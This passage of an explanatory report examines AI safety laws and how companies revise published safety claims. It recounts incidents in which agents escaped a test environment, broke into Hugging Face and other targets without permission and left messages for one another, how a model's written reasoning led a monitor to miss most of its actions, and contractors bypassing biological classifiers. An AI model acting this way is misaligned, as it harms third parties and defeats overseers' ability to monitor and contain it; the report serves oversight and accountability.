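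The second item is a statement of what would make the claim expire, which engineers found missing from DeepMind's published argument about scheming. An adequacy claim might expire if someone finds a universal jailbreak or if users gain a tool the testers did not have. Once the company has written the condition down, the AI Office can ask whether it has occurred.

The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. The first, which relies on another argument by comparison, is for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, judged partly by comparable benchmark scores. The second is for a company that has looked for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

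The AI Office receives the model report, but a company has to publish only a summary of it, and only when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A European official may therefore see a much better argument than a reader in California does.

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving misleading information in answer to a formal request.

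### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and allows higher fines for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a similar measure, S.B. 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states that companies should write and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

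| Law | Enforceable from | What the developer must produce | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A public framework and a transparency report for each release | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A public framework and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2026 | Risk assessment and mitigation, which companies that follow the code document in a model report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

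In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. At the federal level, breaking that pledge carries no fine of its own, but a company that publicly claims to be keeping such a pledge when it isn't may be making a deceptive statement under ordinary consumer law.

Congress is also considering a broad AI bill, which OpenAI and Anthropic support. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave Californians with less protection than they have now. Companies may support regulation for several reasons. OpenAI publicly backed SB 53 in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that this could help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors.

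### When investors rely on the claim

A company that sells shares to the American public takes on a stricter duty. Under the Securities Act of 1933, it must file a registration statement, and it is liable to investors if that document contains a materially false statement or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. An honest mistake doesn't excuse the company, but its directors and the banks selling the shares can escape liability if they investigated with reasonable care.

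The sums are much larger than under SB 53. Suppose a company sells 50 million shares at $100 each, and the price falls to $80 when investors learn that its filing misdescribed a serious safety problem. The buyers could claim up to $1 billion, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had other causes. Under SB 53, a fall in share value doesn't count as damage.

Most safety claims are judgements, such as "we believe the risk is low". In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. Investors are entitled to assume that an opinion has a reasonable basis. A company that called a risk low without mentioning that its own testers had warned otherwise could be liable even if its executives believed the claim.

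In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that companies can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. Anthropic wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI research, so whether it had already met the threshold mattered legally as well as scientifically. Congress has given established public companies some protection for forecasts, but that protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public.

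System cards and blog posts are usually not part of a company's securities filings. Investors can still sue over them under the general rule against securities fraud, but they have to show that the company lied or was reckless and that a reasonable investor would have cared about the claim. Securities law would do little about a false claim that endangered other people but barely affected the company's value.

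### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the reasoning behind SB 53 more fully. It argues that AI changes so quickly that a government that regulates early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report's solution is to make companies produce the evidence. Because the companies have most of the expertise, California trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it. Public bodies then check what the companies say, and legislators can use the results to write better rules.

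The argument is sensible, but it holds only if both halves work, and in California the checking is weak. SB 53 gives no official the right to test a model, as the European Commission can, or to inspect the data behind a system card. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but according to his complaint against OpenAI, they produced only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Whoever is right, the state was still arguing about access to basic facts four months after the attack.

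Ziosi and colleagues recognise much of this. They want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates its own development. They also stress questions the state has yet to settle, such as how detailed a framework must be. The report discloses that some contributors have since moved to organisations it affects, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.

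### Whether liability makes companies say less

A company can avoid making false statements by saying nothing. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that the law's ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. If that happened, companies would not publish the evidence the law was meant to produce.

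SB 53 also requires companies to publish a framework and, for each release, a summary of risk assessments, but a company can choose how much to promise. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has two frameworks. It published one for legal compliance in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. A cautious lawyer would put only what the company is sure to do in the legal document and leave more ambitious plans in the voluntary one. A company could then break an ambitious promise and argue that it was never legally binding.

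That argument might fail in California. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the document's title. The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework fits this definition, especially since OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach. The ban on misleading statements applies to both documents either way.

Companies have kept disclosing risks since SB 53 took effect. In 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold, and Anthropic published long risk reports with embarrassing details. Anthropic was blunter about automated research in its share filing than in its August report, which suggests that liability for omissions can make a company disclose more. These are only a few examples, and nobody knows what the companies would have published without the law.

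There is better evidence that companies have become less willing to make firm promises. The Future of Life Institute found, according to KQED, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Competition alone could explain this, but SB 53 adds to the incentive to avoid firm promises, because a company can clearly break a promise to pause at a stated score but can hardly break one to "consider appropriate measures". In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could defend itself with its own reading of a rule whose wording it called ambiguous.

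A company can fully comply with SB 53 while promising very little, which gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring frameworks to contain specific commitments, so that a vague framework would violate the law. The European code partly does this by requiring companies to state the conditions under which their justification would fail.

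## When a published claim has to be revised

A safety claim can be true when a company publishes it and false a few months later, even if the model hasn't changed. Users find better prompts and tools, attackers find ways past a filter, and the company connects the model to new systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in one test could be over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A claim about ChatGPT may be wrong about the same model running without that software and those instructions.

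Further training can also undermine a claim. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on exercises that rewarded it for stopping when a task had no legitimate solution. It instead released a version trained without them, which staff found more usable and which did only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

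Wider access raises the risk even if new users are as trustworthy as the old ones. Suppose one person in 100,000 would misuse a model. The chance that at least one such person has access is about 1% with 1,000 users and about 39% with 50,000.

Other claims are wrong from the start, and the company finds out later. The most important revisions of 2026 were mostly of this kind.

### Saying when a claim expires

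A company can state in advance what would make it reopen a claim. For example, it could write that its model adds little risk of biological misuse as of July 15, and that the claim lapses after six months or as soon as one of these things happens:

- the company trains the model further, or a new tool raises its score on a named test by more than a stated amount
- more than 1,000 people have access without the usual filters
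- a planted test request gets through on any platform where the filters should be running
- a jailbreak keeps working for more than three days

These conditions are useful only if someone checks them regularly. They also have to cover every route to the model, including routes that customers never see.

OpenAI has adopted some conditions of this kind. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and it must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. The second rule matters more because six months is a long time in this field. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within four months. OpenAI applies its framework to internal models only in some cases,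 which leaves a gap.

### The date covered and the date published

Anthropic published its August Risk Report on August 14, but the report covers the period only to July 15. In those 30 days, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident involving Mythos 5. Mowshowitz said a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

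Anthropic considered the new incidents when it rated the risk of misalignment. This made the rating more useful but made it less clear what date the rating describes, because the institute ran its tests in late July. Anthropic (2025) had been clearer about dates in its pilot report on sabotage. It described the risk as of early summer 2025, relied mainly on evidence up to August 20, and explained that it had made some later edits in response to reviewers.

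The delay grows when other documents rely on the report. Anthropic cited the August report in the system card for Opus 5.5, 69 days after the date the report covers.

### Eleven months without biological filters

The August report also corrected an old rating. The Next Web reports that Anthropic launched its biological classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but that until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with models and judge their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, which generated around 133 million exchanges.

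A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached Anthropic's reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. Anthropic thinks that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

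Anthropic still had the conversations, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 transcripts and 30 randomly chosen ones from the exercises. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

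Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is reasonable, since a weapons project would probably need help over weeks, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having identified the dangerous conversations.

In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It now rates the risk at that time as "low". The February report did not consider that misuse could happen on the contractor platforms, so better evidence about the classifiers would not have corrected the rating. Sending a forbidden request through one of the platforms would have exposed the problem in minutes.

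A few contractors also exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and cut off access within 90 minutes.

### From "very low" to "low" on misalignment

In its spring report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised the rating to "low" in August because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

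Anthropic started looking for such incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. By the next day it had found the three break-ins by its own models. It told the affected organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

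The AI Security Institute then reported that models had also misbehaved in its own tests, where it had deliberately given them internet access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets without permission. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic revised its explanation of its own three incidents after about six weeks. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe that everything they found was simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

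In early September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and found that stronger hints that the target was real made little difference to its behavior, and that it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about its beliefs based on what it wrote. The newest model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

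Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing in about 30%. The newer models seem better, though Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet. None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had revealed misalignment this severe.

### What the Hugging Face incident disproved

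OpenAI's incident began when its agents got stuck on a hacking test. They found a previously unknown flaw in software the test environment relied on, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They also left messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

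Companies had assumed that they could safely remove a model's safeguards to measure what it could do, because an isolated test environment would contain it. In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) still described the environment as "highly isolated". The incident proved the assumption false for a model that can find unknown flaws in the software that confines it. It also exposed a limit of published claims about safeguards. These claims usually describe the released product, so they could all be true while an unreleased model without those safeguards does serious damage.

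OpenAI had monitoring that could have helped but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and strengthened the isolation of its test environments. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly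 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company, too, had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now check that the test environment is sealed, check that each challenge is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen.

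### How soon the public finds out

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it. But the public learned about another incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, from a press report. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and admitted that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

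On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company. EU law already requires developers of the most capable models to report a serious incident to the AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

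A disclosure deadline helps only if the company knows that something has happened.

| What happened | When it began | When the company found or fixed it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing biological classifiers at Anthropic | May 2025 | April 2026 | August 14, 2026 |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Early September 2026 |
| Earliest of the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July | April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | July 30, 2026 |
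| OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |

Anthropic published its July findings six days after making them, well within 15 days, but the earliest break-in it reported had gone unnoticed for about three months. Representative Casar's office objected in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The classifier gap was disclosed four months after it ended, and a deadline could have shortened that delay.

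### Making old claims possible to check

Anthropic could reassess its February rating because it had kept the contractors' conversations. It had no such record when an agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, because the employee who started the agent was exempt from logging. Anthropic learned of the problem only from the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this.

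Full logs matter because live monitoring often covers only a sample. Anthropic monitored 0.2% of the category of traffic in which the cyber incidents happened. When Anthropic later ran its monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

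Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and Anthropic samples each one independently. With the reasoning included, the chance of flagging at least one action is:

1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.01)^1000 ≈ 2%

With the reasoning removed, the figure is about 63%. A company that keeps complete transcripts can go back and apply the better method to all of them.

Companies can also lose this ability. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) warned that changes the company was making could prevent it from repeating such investigations, and called for mandatory independent audits.

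A company should also name one person who must reopen a claim when its conditions fail. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know how significant those signs were. The security team fixed the immediate problem, and the tests resumed. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose updates to its governance framework, but permission to propose an update does not oblige anyone to act.

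Corrections should appear where readers will find the original claim. OpenAI added dated updates to the top of its July 21 post, including the news that its models had used accounts on four other services. Anthropic published its new explanation of the July incidents as a separate post, so the July post needs a prominent link to the new one.

### Honest corrections and weak first claims

Anthropic deserves some credit for these revisions. It published the classifier gap in detail, partly to get other developers to look for similar gaps, and The Next Web knew of no rival that had published anything comparable. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face also prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and that search uncovered mistakes Anthropic had made.

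Anthropic gave the model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and published its criticism of the August report. Its review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them.

The direction of the changes suggests that the first claims were too optimistic. If a company's errors were balanced, nobody could predict whether its next revision would make things look better or worse. Yet both ratings rose, the count of incidents went from three to four, and an operational failure was reclassified as misalignment. Companies usually reopen a claim because of bad news, which explains some of this pattern. Anthropic's corrections of small details sometimes went the other way. For example,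 it had written that one model broke into several neighbouring systems, when the model had broken into only one.

Asking whether an ordinary check would have caught the error is more informative. OpenAI could not have looked up a flaw that nobody knew about, though it could have acted on the warning signs in May. Anthropic could have tested its classifiers on the contractor platforms and checked whether its test environments were actually sealed. Both checks were easy, but Anthropic made its original claims without doing them. Its corrections were candid.

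Anthropic wrote that the classifier gap made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. It could respond by first rating a risk "low" and lowering the rating to "very low" only after someone had tried a forbidden request through every route to the model.
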